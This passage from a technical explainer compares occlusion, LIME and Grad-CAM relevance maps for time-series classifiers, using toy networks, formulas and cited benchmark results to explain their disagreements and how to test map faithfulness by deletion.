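| Occlusion, probability | 0.905 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| LIME with equal weights, probability | 0.905 | 0.476 | 0.250 |
| Grad-CAM, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
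| Derivative of the probability | 0.271 | 0.0007 | 0.000002 |

The last row shows saturation most plainly. The probability is so close to 1 that a slight change in a pulse barely affects it. Garreau and Mardaoui warn of this when they explain why they averaged derivatives along a path instead of taking one at the original image.

For a network with a single logit, saturation shrinks the probability drops that occlusion measures but doesn't reorder them. The probability always falls when the logit falls, so the window that lowers the logit most also lowers the probability most. Averaging over overlapping windows can still change the order, and rounding may erase very small drops.

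Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids saturation, but not redundancy inside the network. Suppose the network takes the stronger of the two pulses instead of their sum, so that $z=6\max(a_1,a_2)-3$. The intact signal has a logit of 3, and removing either pulse leaves it at 3, so the second pulse adds nothing even before the logit is converted to a probability. Occlusion on the logit therefore gives both pulses zero, while LIME gives each of them 3. Grad-CAM still marks them equally, because it applies one weight to the whole feature map.

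### What separates occlusion from LIME

Both examples follow from one formula. For a given signal, segmentation and fill, the score depends only on which segments are on. Let $z_j$ be 1 if segment $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. One can always write the score as a constant plus a sum of products of these switches. For the first network, with single steps as segments, it is

$$f=2\,(z_3+z_4+z_5-z_3z_4-z_4z_5)$$

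Each raised step brings a rise of 2, but two neighbouring raised steps share one rise, so the formula subtracts 2 for each such pair. It reproduces all eight scores in the table. For the probability in the two-pulse example, the formula is

$$p=0.047+0.905\,z_1+0.905\,z_2-0.858\,z_1z_2$$

For a single product of $p$ segments multiplied by $c$, occlusion removes one segment while all the others are on. The product falls from $c$ to 0, so each of its segments gets $c$. In LIME with equal weights, switching a segment on changes the product only if its other $p-1$ segments are on, which happens in one mask out of $2^{p-1}$. Each segment therefore gets $c/2^{p-1}$, as it does for the all-or-nothing detector. Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations of its terms. The same is true of occlusion, so the contributions of the products add up.

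Step 4 of the first example belongs to both pairs. Occlusion gives it 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and LIME gives it 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For each pulse in the second example, occlusion gives 0.905 − 0.858 = 0.047, and LIME gives 0.905 − 0.429 = 0.476.

The sign of a product shows how the segments interact. A negative product means the segments share some evidence, so occlusion gives them lower scores than LIME does. A positive product means they contribute more together than separately, like the parts of a pattern that the network recognises only as a whole. In that case, occlusion gives every part the full value, while LIME divides that value too many times.

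If the score contains no products of two or more segments, it is additive over the segments. In this linear case, occlusion and LIME give the same values. They can also agree on a segment by chance, if its positive and negative products cancel.

Additivity depends on the network, the segments and the output being explained. The first network's score is not additive over single steps, but it is additive when the whole pulse is one segment. The second network is additive in its logit but not in its probability. Longer segments often make a classifier more nearly additive because they contain the interactions between neighbouring steps, but the map then does not show which part of a segment mattered.

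Ancona and colleagues address the same problem with a property they call sensitivity-*n*. A method has it if, for every group of *n* features, the relevances add up to the drop in score from removing the whole group. Occlusion of single features satisfies this by definition for groups of one. It fails for the whole pulse in the first example, where its values add up to −2 but removing the pulse lowers the score by 2. LIME's values (1, 0, 1) add up to the correct 2, but none of them matches the drop from removing that step alone. Ancona and colleagues prove that neither occlusion nor any of the four gradient methods they study can satisfy the property for all group sizes unless the model is linear.

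They also found signs of redundancy in a trained network that recognised handwritten digits with 98 to 99% accuracy. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients marked the empty space in the middle, while occlusion of single pixels did not. When they deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's ranking lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients did better. Their explanation is that the pixels in the middle matter little individually but do matter together.

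### How LIME turns into occlusion

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove features, which model output they measure, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion and the image version of LIME both replace features with fixed values and measure the prediction, so in this scheme they differ only in the summary. Covert and colleagues prove that if LIME's kernel gives weight only to masks that blank at most one segment, LIME's coefficients equal occlusion's drops in the prediction.

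With 20 segments, there are 21 such masks, and the linear model has 21 unknowns (20 coefficients and a constant). It can therefore fit all 21 scores perfectly, but only if each coefficient equals the drop for its segment.

If the kernel instead gives all masks the same weight, the coefficients are Banzhaf values. timeXplain uses Kernel SHAP's kernel, which gives Shapley values. Covert and colleagues consider these the most complete summary. For the first network, the Shapley values are (1, 0, 1), the same as LIME's equal-weight coefficients, so preferring them would not resolve the disagreement with Grad-CAM.

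LIME's usual kernel lies between these extremes. As it narrows, masks that blank two or more segments lose weight faster than those that blank one, so without a penalty the coefficients approach occlusion's drops. The number of segments matters as much as the kernel width, however. Suppose we explain the probability in the two-pulse example with the standard image kernel, which has a width of 0.25:

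| Segments | Weighting | Coefficient of each pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one for each pulse | Equal weights | 0.476 |
| Twenty, two of which contain a pulse | Standard kernel | 0.44 |
| Two, one for each pulse | Standard kernel | 0.048 |
| Occlusion | | 0.047 |

With two segments, the mask that removes both pulses blanks the entire signal and gets a weight of 0.0003. It therefore has almost no effect on LIME's fit, and the result matches occlusion's. With 20 segments, a mask can remove both pulses and still keep most of the signal, so such masks get enough weight to affect the fit, and the coefficient is close to the equal-weight value. Someone who changes only the number of segments may therefore change how local the explanation is without noticing.

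LIME also approaches occlusion only if its sample contains the masks that blank a single segment. If each of 20 segments is off half the time, only 20 of about a million possible masks do this, and a sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including even one. A fixed ridge penalty adds to the problem. As the kernel narrows, the samples lose weight but the penalty stays the same, so it pulls the coefficients towards zero.

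Work on LIME for tabular data suggests more reasons for caution. On a toy dataset, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that a narrower kernel made the linear model fit better but its coefficients less stable between runs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that all coefficients vanish when the kernel is very narrow, and that a coefficient can change sign at intermediate widths, so it recommends a wide kernel. A wide kernel helps make the map stable, but it also makes LIME less like occlusion.

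### When Grad-CAM agrees as well

Grad-CAM doesn't blank anything, so it needs more conditions to match the other two. The following are sufficient:

1. Occlusion and LIME measure the logit.
2. The network ends in average pooling with one weight per feature map, and Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer.
3. Blanking a segment silences the cells that belong to it and changes no other cell, whatever else is blank.
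4. No cell counts against the class, or the user leaves out Grad-CAM's final ReLU.
5. The user adds up Grad-CAM's values over the cells of each segment, before any rescaling or interpolation.

Under the second condition, the Grad-CAM values $L(t)$ add up to the logit minus its constant. The third makes each segment's share switch on and off with that segment alone. The logit of a partly blanked signal is then

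$$z=b+\sum_j z_j\sum_{t\in J_j}L(t)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of cells in segment $j$. This is additive, so occlusion's drop and LIME's coefficient for a segment both equal the sum of the Grad-CAM values inside it.

If the pulse is treated as one segment, the first network meets all five conditions, and all three methods give that segment a value of 2. If each step is its own segment, the network fails the third condition, because blanking step 4 activates the cell at step 5. The two-pulse network meets all five conditions when the methods are applied to the logit, and each method gives each pulse a value of 6. Using the probability instead breaks the first condition.

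On real signals, the third condition will rarely hold exactly. In the standard network without strides, each cell depends on 14 readings. If the segments are 25 steps long, the receptive fields of 13 out of every 25 cells cross a border. In a network whose cells depend on 750 readings, every receptive field crosses one. The condition may still hold approximately if the signal is quiet around the borders, which is one reason to place the borders in quiet stretches.

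When the second condition fails, Grad-CAM can mark places that occlusion and LIME would correctly leave blank. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes an image network built so that it could not use the lower part of the picture. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave that part positive scores.

Averaging a dense layer's weights can have this effect, as in the earlier two-cell example. The score there is additive over the cells, so occlusion and LIME can agree while Grad-CAM is wrong.

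To match occlusion in general, methods that take gradients all the way back to the readings need the score to be linear in the readings themselves, as Ancona and colleagues assume in their proof. Suppose instead that the score is $a_1^2+a_2^2$ and $a_1$ is 3. Occlusion and LIME both give the first part 9, because the score is additive, but multiplying the input by the score's derivative gives 3 × 6 = 18. Grad-CAM needs linearity only from its chosen layer onwards, so nonlinear functions in earlier layers don't by themselves make it disagree with occlusion.

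Ancona and colleagues left Grad-CAM out of their comparison because it works only on convolutional networks. The methods they did compare gave nearly the same results on one trained network, a shallow one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. That network behaved almost linearly, so each word contributed about the same amount whatever the other words were. A deeper classifier for signals is unlikely to be so close to linear.

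### A good fit in one neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains in general why explanation methods disagree. It shows that eight methods, including occlusion and LIME, fit a linear model to the classifier around the input. The methods differ in how they measure the error of that fit and in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which they compare the two models. To create these inputs, occlusion removes one feature at a time, LIME removes random combinations of features, and the plain gradient makes tiny changes.

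They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the linear model can't represent the classifier exactly, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in some other neighbourhood. The unavoidable error depends on how far the classifier is from being linear.

We can check this on the first network. In any linear model of the three switches, the predictions for "all three steps on" and "none on" have the same sum as the predictions for "steps 3 and 5 on" and "step 4 on", because each pair switches every step on exactly once. The true scores add up to 2 + 0 = 2 for the first pair and 4 + 2 = 6 for the second. The errors on the four masks must account for this difference of 4, so at least one prediction must be off by 1 or more.

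| Steps on | True score | Predicted from the occlusion map | Predicted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| none | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Occlusion is exact in the four rows it was built from but predicts a score of 4 for an empty signal. LIME is never off by more than 1, which is the best any linear model can do, but it gets the score of the intact signal wrong. LIME accounts for half the variation in the scores.

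Han and colleagues tested the theorem on a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 health and economic figures. They removed the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced these features with zeros, LIME, occlusion and three related methods did best. When they added random noise to them instead, the plain gradient and its smoothed version did best. LIME and occlusion also produced similar explanations, but this may not carry over to signals, which have to be divided into segments and whose neighbouring readings are more likely to duplicate each other.

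Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM from the eight methods, along with methods whose maps they describe as independent of the model. Grouping it with those methods seems too harsh, since its maps changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. A simpler reason to exclude it is that Grad-CAM assigns relevance to hidden cells, while the theory concerns functions of the input. For a network with average pooling, Grad-CAM without its ReLU would fit the theory if one treated the last feature maps as the input.

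Theorists disagree about what a good explanation should recover. Han and colleagues want it to recover a linear model's weights, so for continuous data they recommend the plain gradient and its relatives over LIME and occlusion. Ancona and colleagues distinguish between two purposes with an example in which an investment of 100,000 dollars grows by a factor of 1.05 and another of 1,000 dollars grows by a factor of 10. The second investment has the larger weight, so an extra dollar should go there, but the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

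A relevance map is supposed to show how much each step counted towards the score, which is the second kind of question. The contribution is therefore the better target, and it isn't a defect that LIME and occlusion don't return the bare weights. Han and colleagues' recommendation makes more sense for someone who wants to know how a small change in the signal would affect the classifier.

Even a correct map may reveal little about the classifier. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single decision gives no tangible information about a model unless we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. For example, if we knew that the score was additive, we could use the occlusion map (0, −2, 0) to predict the score of every partly blanked signal. But the score isn't additive, and the same method gives the wrong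 score for the empty signal.

For someone who can still run the classifier, the paper goes too far in concluding that current explanations are "meaningless" without such assumptions. They can test for additivity by blanking two segments together and checking whether the drop in probability equals the sum of the separate drops. For the two pulses, the separate drops add up to 0.095, while the joint drop is 0.952.

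### Causes and their direction

The table lists the causes found in the two examples, together with those that follow from how each method builds its map.

| Cause | Direction in which it shifts relevance | Method affected |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: several pieces of evidence duplicate each other | Towards zero on every copy | Occlusion most, LIME less |
| Saturation: the probability is near its ceiling | Towards zero on all the evidence | Occlusion and LIME on the probability, occlusion more strongly |
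| A pattern that counts only as a whole | Up to the full drop on every part | Occlusion |
| The same pattern cut into several segments | Down by half for every further segment | LIME |
| A fill that creates new activity | Below zero where the blanking creates it | Occlusion and LIME |
| Wide windows or long segments | Evenly onto all steps inside, including unused ones | Occlusion and LIME |
| A narrow kernel or very few segments | Towards occlusion's values | LIME |
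| A filter that responds to one part of a pattern | Onto that part and away from the rest | Grad-CAM |
| A dense layer, with one averaged weight per feature map | Onto the most active cells, even unused ones | Grad-CAM |
| The final ReLU | Up to zero for evidence against the class | Grad-CAM |
| Rescaling to the map's maximum | Up to 1 at the peak, however weak the evidence | Grad-CAM |
| Coarse cells and interpolation | Outwards onto neighbouring steps | Grad-CAM |

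## How large the disagreement is on real signals, and how to trace its cause

We listed the score of every blanked signal for the two small networks, but this is impossible for a real recording. Researchers instead summarize the difference between two maps as a single number. They have several ways to calculate it, and the same two maps can look similar by one measure and very different by another.

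### Measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation compares two maps value by value. If $R(t)$ and $S(t)$ are the maps and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ their averages over time, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (R(t)-\bar R)(S(t)-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (R(t)-\bar R)^2\;\sum_t (S(t)-\bar S)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if one map is a vertically stretched or shifted copy of the other, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the other upside down. Rescaling a Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change the correlation, but removing the map's negative values does.

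Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the steps, so a single very high peak can't dominate. But unimportant steps count as much as important ones. If a network uses 50 of 500 steps, the order of the other 450 strongly affects the result, and that order is often noise.

One way to avoid this is to take the top 10% of steps from each map and compute their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of steps in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections would score about 0.05.

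All of these measures compare each step only with the same step in the other map. Suppose a signal has 50 steps, and both maps are zero except for a small peak with the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The peak covers steps 18 to 22 in one map and steps 23 to 27 in the other, a shift of only 10 milliseconds at 500 readings per second. The two curves look alike, but their top 10% (five steps each) have no steps in common, so the overlap is 0. The Pearson correlation is −0.09 and the rank correlation is −0.11.

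Averaging both maps over blocks of ten steps helps, but not reliably. Here the border after step 20 cuts the first peak in two, and the Pearson correlation rises only to 0.25. The correlation would be 1 if both peaks lay inside one block. A more informative method is to slide one map along the other and report the highest correlation and the shift that produces it. Here that is a correlation of 1 at a shift of five steps.

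Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists about what they regard as disagreement between explanation methods. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. To judge disagreement, most looked at which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable.

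That is too pessimistic for occlusion and LIME, which both measure changes in the score and give equal values when the score is additive. But it explains why Krishna and colleagues built their six measures on order and sign alone. To illustrate them, suppose occlusion and LIME give these values to five segments:

| Segment | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6 | −5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
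| LIME | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If we rank the segments by size, ignoring the sign, and look at the top four where a measure requires it, the results are:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top segments that both maps share (A, B, C) | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top segments with the same rank (A, B) | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top segments with the same sign (A, C) | 2/4 |
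| Signed rank agreement | Shared top segments with the same rank and sign (A) | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all five segments | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of segments that both maps put in the same order | 8/10 |

The same pair of maps can thus score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.8 depending on the measure, so "moderate agreement" means little unless the paper names the measure.

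Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to tables, news texts and photographs, but not to time series, and they tested neither occlusion nor Grad-CAM. On the texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they used the same patches, while two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had one of 0.001. Using the same coarse patches probably increases agreement, but LIME and Kernel SHAP are also closely related, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the patches. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME with attention and four other methods on language tasks and found that in most cases none of them agreed.

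A high correlation can also be misleading, because two smooth maps of unrelated things can correlate by accident far more easily than two jagged ones. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), an image study that compared maps between networks, suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps and the noise in LIME may influence such correlations.

Two maps of a signal will also resemble each other if both follow the signal's height, whatever the network has learned. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) applied 13 gradient-based methods, not including Grad-CAM, to networks that detect four heart conditions from ECGs. The maps from integrated gradients had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the signal's height, and maps from several other methods also followed it.

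Occlusion and LIME with a zero fill may share this tendency, since blanking a stretch that is already close to zero hardly changes the input. Correlating each map with the distance between the signal and its fill can test for this. If those correlations are as high as the one between the two maps, the maps' agreement is little evidence of which parts of the signal the classifier uses.

In the same study, even related methods gave very different results on the same network. Doctors check for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, by looking at the ST segment, a low stretch after the main spike. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the network's score back through it layer by layer. One version of this method put 4.6% of its relevance on the ST segment, and a modified version put 63.8% there. A random map would have put 38.1% there.

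### Twelve methods on six datasets

In an older benchmark, *Time to Focus* (2022), Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues compared 12 methods, including occlusion and LIME, on six time-series datasets. They trained a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an early image network, on each dataset and explained 100 test signals. They tuned none of the methods, to keep the comparison fair.

The study measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, the rank correlation and the overlap of the top 10%. The pattern of agreement was much the same on every dataset. Feature ablation and feature permutation, two relatives of occlusion, gave almost the same maps. Kernel SHAP and Dynamask, which learns a mask for each signal, resembled the other methods least, and LIME also resembled the others less than most methods did.

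This isn't surprising for Dynamask, which marks nearly every step as either important or unimportant. LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random masks, so sampling noise is an obvious possible cause. Two other measures in the benchmark are relevant here. Sensitivity is how much a map changes when the signal changes slightly, and continuity is the average difference in relevance between neighbouring steps. Lower values are better for both.

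| Dataset (steps × channels) | Sensitivity, occlusion | Sensitivity, LIME | Continuity, occlusion | Continuity, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly (50 × 3) | 0.065 | 0.822 | 0.062 | 0.112 |
| CharacterTrajectories (182 × 3) | 0.017 | 0.499 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| ECG5000 (140 × 1) | 0.031 | 0.141 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| FaceDetection (62 × 144) | 0.051 | 1.561 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| FordA (500 × 1) | 0.025 | 0.697 | 0.054 | 0.088 |
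| UWaveGestureLibraryAll (945 × 1) | 0.035 | 0.638 | 0.028 | 0.093 |

On the FordA engine recordings, LIME's map changed 27 times as much as occlusion's, with a score of 0.697. The four methods that rely on random samples (LIME, Kernel SHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling) scored between 0.55 and 1.04, while the other eight scored 0.10 or less. That pattern fits sampling noise well. A second run on the unchanged signal would have shown how much of LIME's score was due to that noise.

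The continuity scores are harder to interpret. Occlusion's overlapping windows smooth its maps, so a low score isn't evidence that the network uses long stretches of the signal. LIME's 0.001 on FaceDetection, the best score in the table, may only show that its map is mostly zeros. Each example in that dataset has 8,928 readings, and a map also scores as very continuous when a penalty has set nearly all coefficients to zero.

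Mercier and colleagues also started from an all-zero signal and restored the readings in order of relevance. They measured what share of the readings they had to restore before 90% of the predictions matched those on the intact signals. On FordA, this took 43% of the readings in occlusion's order and 79% in LIME's. On UWaveGestureLibraryAll, a set of hand movements, it took 33% with occlusion and 13% with LIME. The two methods were close on ECG5000 (9% for occlusion and 8% for LIME) and CharacterTrajectories (19% and 15%). So LIME's ranking of the readings was not consistently worse, even though its maps were noisier.

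Infidelity is the average error in predicting from a map how the score changes under random changes to the signal. It hardly separated the methods. On FordA, it was 1.375 for occlusion and 1.373 for LIME, although their maps were very different.

When Mercier and colleagues trained the network on shuffled labels, the new maps had correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.2 with the old ones, so the disagreement isn't caused by some methods ignoring the network.

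Grad-CAM is missing from the benchmark because Mercier and colleagues excluded methods that require the user to choose an internal layer. It could also have blurred the relevance on their AlexNet, which shortens the series by a factor of 16 before its last convolutional layer and leaves about 31 cells for a FordA recording. Because the network ends in three dense layers, averaging the derivatives could have misplaced the relevance too.

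### How much one method disagrees with itself

Judging whether a correlation of 0.3 between two methods is poor requires a baseline. One possible baseline is how well a single method agrees with itself after a small change that shouldn't matter much.

In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same stretch of real data in the first, middle or last third of a longer input and filled the rest with random noise. They then compared each method's rankings of those readings across the three positions. For feature ablation on ECG data, the rank correlation was 0.83 with a recurrent network, 0.05 with a convolutional network and −0.04 with a transformer.

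Some of that change may be legitimate, since a network can use the same reading differently when it appears in a different place. But the results for the convolutional network and the transformer are so low that a weak correlation between two methods would not have stood out. Balestra and colleagues did not test LIME or Grad-CAM.

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a similar baseline for occlusion by measuring how much its maps change when the signal changes slightly. They trained five small convolutional networks to recognise 15 kinds of disturbance in the voltage of a power grid, such as a sag (a temporary drop) or a swell (a temporary rise). They averaged the five networks' occlusion maps, then added a little noise to the signals and repeated the procedure. For the seven kinds of disturbance that don't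 fill most of the recording, the correlation between the original and new maps was 0.29 with noise at 30 decibels and 0.11 with stronger noise at 20 decibels. Shifting the signal by four readings changed the maps much less, with a correlation of about 0.82 after the maps were realigned.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion on photographs, which is close to occlusion's correlation with itself under the milder noise. The two figures come from different data and different kinds of correlation, so they don't show that the disagreements are equally large. Still, occlusion's low correlation with itself is a reason to measure each method's self-agreement before blaming a difference on the choice of method.

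### All three methods on the same networks

Chen and colleagues also ran LIME and Grad-CAM on these networks. They scored each method against the known location of the disturbance but did not compare the maps with one another. The scores still limit how similar the maps could have been.

For each signal, they selected as many top-ranked steps as the disturbance had and measured the Jaccard similarity between this selection and the disturbance. On swells, the average was 0.773 for occlusion and 0.308 for Grad-CAM. One minus the Jaccard similarity satisfies the triangle inequality, so if occlusion's selection is close to the disturbance and Grad-CAM's is far from it, the two selections can't be very close to each other. Their average similarity on swells was therefore at most 1 − (0.773 − 0.308) = 0.535, and could have been much lower. For other disturbances, the two methods' scores are closer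 together, and the limit is too loose to be useful.

The settings make some disagreement almost inevitable. Each signal had 640 readings. Occlusion measured changes in the probability using a window of 60 readings. LIME divided the signal into 40 segments of 16 readings and estimated their coefficients from only 128 masks. Grad-CAM used the fourth convolutional layer. Chen and colleagues also made all negative relevance values positive before scoring, so a stretch with evidence against the class counted as much as one with evidence for it.

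They attribute some of Grad-CAM's weak results to its coarse resolution over time, but this explanation doesn't fit the network they describe. All of its filters move one step at a time, and the last feature maps still have 630 cells before the final pooling. By our count, a cell in the fourth convolutional layer depends on only 11 readings.

The final max pooling is a more likely cause. It makes the score depend directly on one cell per feature map, but Grad-CAM applies its averaged weight to every cell in the map. If this is the cause, a finer layer wouldn't help, while HiResCAM would show only the cells that the pooling passed on.

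### What applied studies report

Most people see these maps in applied papers, usually as illustrations. In their large ECG study, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues applied both LIME and Grad-CAM to each of two models. They reviewed examples by eye and found that Grad-CAM generally highlighted more clinically valuable parts of the signal, such as extra beats in a case of atrial fibrillation and the raised ST segment in a heart attack. The maps for the model trained on labels alone were more spread out, especially with LIME.

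Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues describe this as qualitative insight, not a full assessment, and they give no figure for how well the two methods agreed. Their preference for Grad-CAM is also based on how plausible its maps looked. LIME measured the effect on the predicted probability, while Grad-CAM used the gradient of the target score in a late layer. When the two maps differ, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the output, the segments or the method itself.

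Work on atrial fibrillation shows how little one can conclude from a single method. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Images* (Krasteva, Stoyanov and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier report, evidently by Khorsheed and Karim (2024), in which Grad-CAM focused on parts of the ECG that were irrelevant to the decision. Krasteva and colleagues' own Grad-CAM maps matched what cardiologists look at, but they had turned 30 seconds of ECG into a coloured image of stacked heartbeats and adapted networks trained on photographs.

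These two findings don't contradict each other. Grad-CAM may have been wrong in the first case, or the network may have used regions that a doctor would ignore. Krasteva and colleagues applied no second method, so their study can't show which explanation is right or how closely different methods agree.

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, varied the settings of LIME more systematically. Their convolutional network performed regression rather than classification, estimating how much longer an aircraft engine would last. Each of the 256 test examples had 20 channels and 160 time steps. They divided the series either into equal windows or into segments chosen to vary as little as possible internally, and tried five ways of filling in the parts LIME removed.

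| LIME's fill | Same map for the same input | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0.55 |
| One | 100% | 0.35 |
| Mean of the segment | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| Normally distributed noise | 0.8% | 0.13 |
| Uniformly distributed noise | 1.2% | 0.11 |

Stability here is the rank correlation between how far apart the inputs are and how far apart their maps are. Changing only the fill changed stability by a factor of five. Random fills give a different map each time, but the mean of a segment isn't random, so the 0.4% is puzzling. Something else must have varied between those runs.

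Grad-CAM had a stability of 0.65, and Solís-Martín and colleagues judged it the best method overall. However, they had modified it and searched for its best layer and weights. They did not report the two segmentations separately or compare the LIME and Grad-CAM maps with each other. The study therefore shows that the fill strongly affects LIME, but not whether a better fill would bring LIME's maps closer to Grad-CAM's.

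### Tracing the cause

Krishna and colleagues also asked users what they do when explanations conflict. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Users of a time-series classifier can do better, because most of the causes in the previous section depend on a setting they can change. They can change one setting at a time and measure the agreement after each change.

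The first thing to check is LIME's noise, since it can hide every other cause. This means running LIME several times on the same network, signal and class with different random seeds, then correlating the maps. If two runs have a correlation of $r$, a single run can't be expected to correlate at more than about $\sqrt r$ with any noise-free map. With $r=0.5$ the limit is 0.71, even if occlusion matches LIME's long-run average perfectly. Averaging ten runs raises the limit to 0.95. Averaging doesn't undo the shrinkage caused by a penalty in LIME's regression, so more masks and a weaker penalty are better if there is time. If LIME agrees with occlusion much more once the noise is reduced, much of the disagreement was noise.

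Keeping the same network matters because differences between networks also change the maps. Chen and colleagues show that the total variation in a set of LIME maps is the sum of the variation from differences between networks and the variation from LIME's own sampling. Their experiment gave each network its own random masks, so it measured the total but couldn't separate the two parts. In the later steps, reusing the same masks before and after each change also helps, so that the effect of new masks isn't mistaken for an effect of the setting.

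The next step is to make all three methods explain the same output, preferably the logit. If the occlusion and LIME maps then agree better, as they did in the two-pulse example, saturation caused at least part of the disagreement. For a classifier with a single logit, Grad-CAM's rescaled map stays the same, so if it agrees better with the other two maps, those maps must have changed.

The next step is to give occlusion the same segments as LIME and blank them one by one, without overlap. This removes differences that come only from a wide window or a badly placed border. Shifting all the borders by half a segment is an extra test that takes little compute. If the maps change a lot, a border probably cuts through a pattern that the network detects only as a whole.

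After the segments, the next thing to check is the fill. Both methods should first use the same fill, then both should switch to another, for example from zero to a straight line. If a negative value disappears after the switch, it was probably an artefact of the first fill. A positive value may disappear for the same reason, or because the straight line restored the evidence it was supposed to remove.

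Occlusion and LIME now use the same output, segments and fill. If they still differ by more than LIME's noise and penalty can explain, the segments must interact, either because some are redundant or because a pattern spans several of them. Blanking the suspected segments in pairs shows which of these is the cause.

The remaining steps bring in Grad-CAM. One is to keep the signs in all maps by leaving out Grad-CAM's final ReLU and not taking absolute values. If this improves the agreement, the methods shared the same evidence against the class, but the ReLU had removed it from Grad-CAM's map. If a segment has opposite signs in two signed maps, the disagreement is more serious than a difference in rank, and a rank correlation that ignores signs would not detect it.

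The next step is to reduce all maps to the coarsest resolution among them. If the segments are equal in length, this means averaging Grad-CAM's uninterpolated values within each one. If the lengths differ, it means summing the values instead, because occlusion and LIME also give one total per segment. If Grad-CAM's cells are longer than the segments, occlusion and LIME have to be rerun with longer segments.

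If a disagreement vanishes at this point, it was only about exact position. For example, with the single pulse in the previous section, the three methods agreed on the pulse as a whole but credited different time steps.

Correlations between coarse maps are less reliable, though, because they compare few values. The correlation between two unrelated sets of $n$ values typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.04 for 500 independent steps but 0.23 for 20 segments, so a correlation of 0.4 over 20 segments could be due to chance. Repeating the comparison on many recordings, and pairing maps from different recordings as a control, better shows what chance alone would produce.

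If Grad-CAM still disagrees with the other two methods, the network's design is the next thing to check. When max pooling or dense layers follow the chosen layer, Grad-CAM can assign relevance to cells that did not contribute, and comparing its map with HiResCAM's is a quick way to check for this. Large receptive fields are harder to deal with because no choice of segments will make the maps comparable. In that case, it makes more sense to delete only the disputed time steps and see whether the score falls.

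## Testing the maps by deleting what they highlight

Deleting the disputed steps is a small version of the deletion test, the usual test of faithfulness. The full test removes more and more of a signal in order of relevance and records the classifier's probability after each removal. As in occlusion, a fill value replaces the removed readings. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop quickly when the most relevant steps are removed first and barely change when the least relevant steps are removed first.

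The test requires only the classifier and the map, so it also works on signals in which no expert has marked the pattern, such as engine noise.

### Two curves and the gap between them

Many studies plot only the curve for deleting the most relevant steps first. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) show in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* that this can mislead in two ways. With an unsuitable fill, the probability may fall from 1 to 0 after one or two deletions, regardless of which steps are deleted, so every map looks excellent. If a method ranks the steps in exactly the wrong order, the curve falls slowly and the method looks poor, even though reversing its ranking would give a very good map. Also plotting the curve for deleting the least relevant steps first makes both problems easy to see.

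The simplest summary of the two curves is the degradation score, which is the average gap between them. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, define it as

$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i-M_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of deletions, $M_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ deletions with the most relevant steps first, and $L_i$ is the same probability with the least relevant steps first. The score lies between −1 and 1. A score near 0 means the order of deletion makes little difference, and a negative score means the map ranks the steps backwards.

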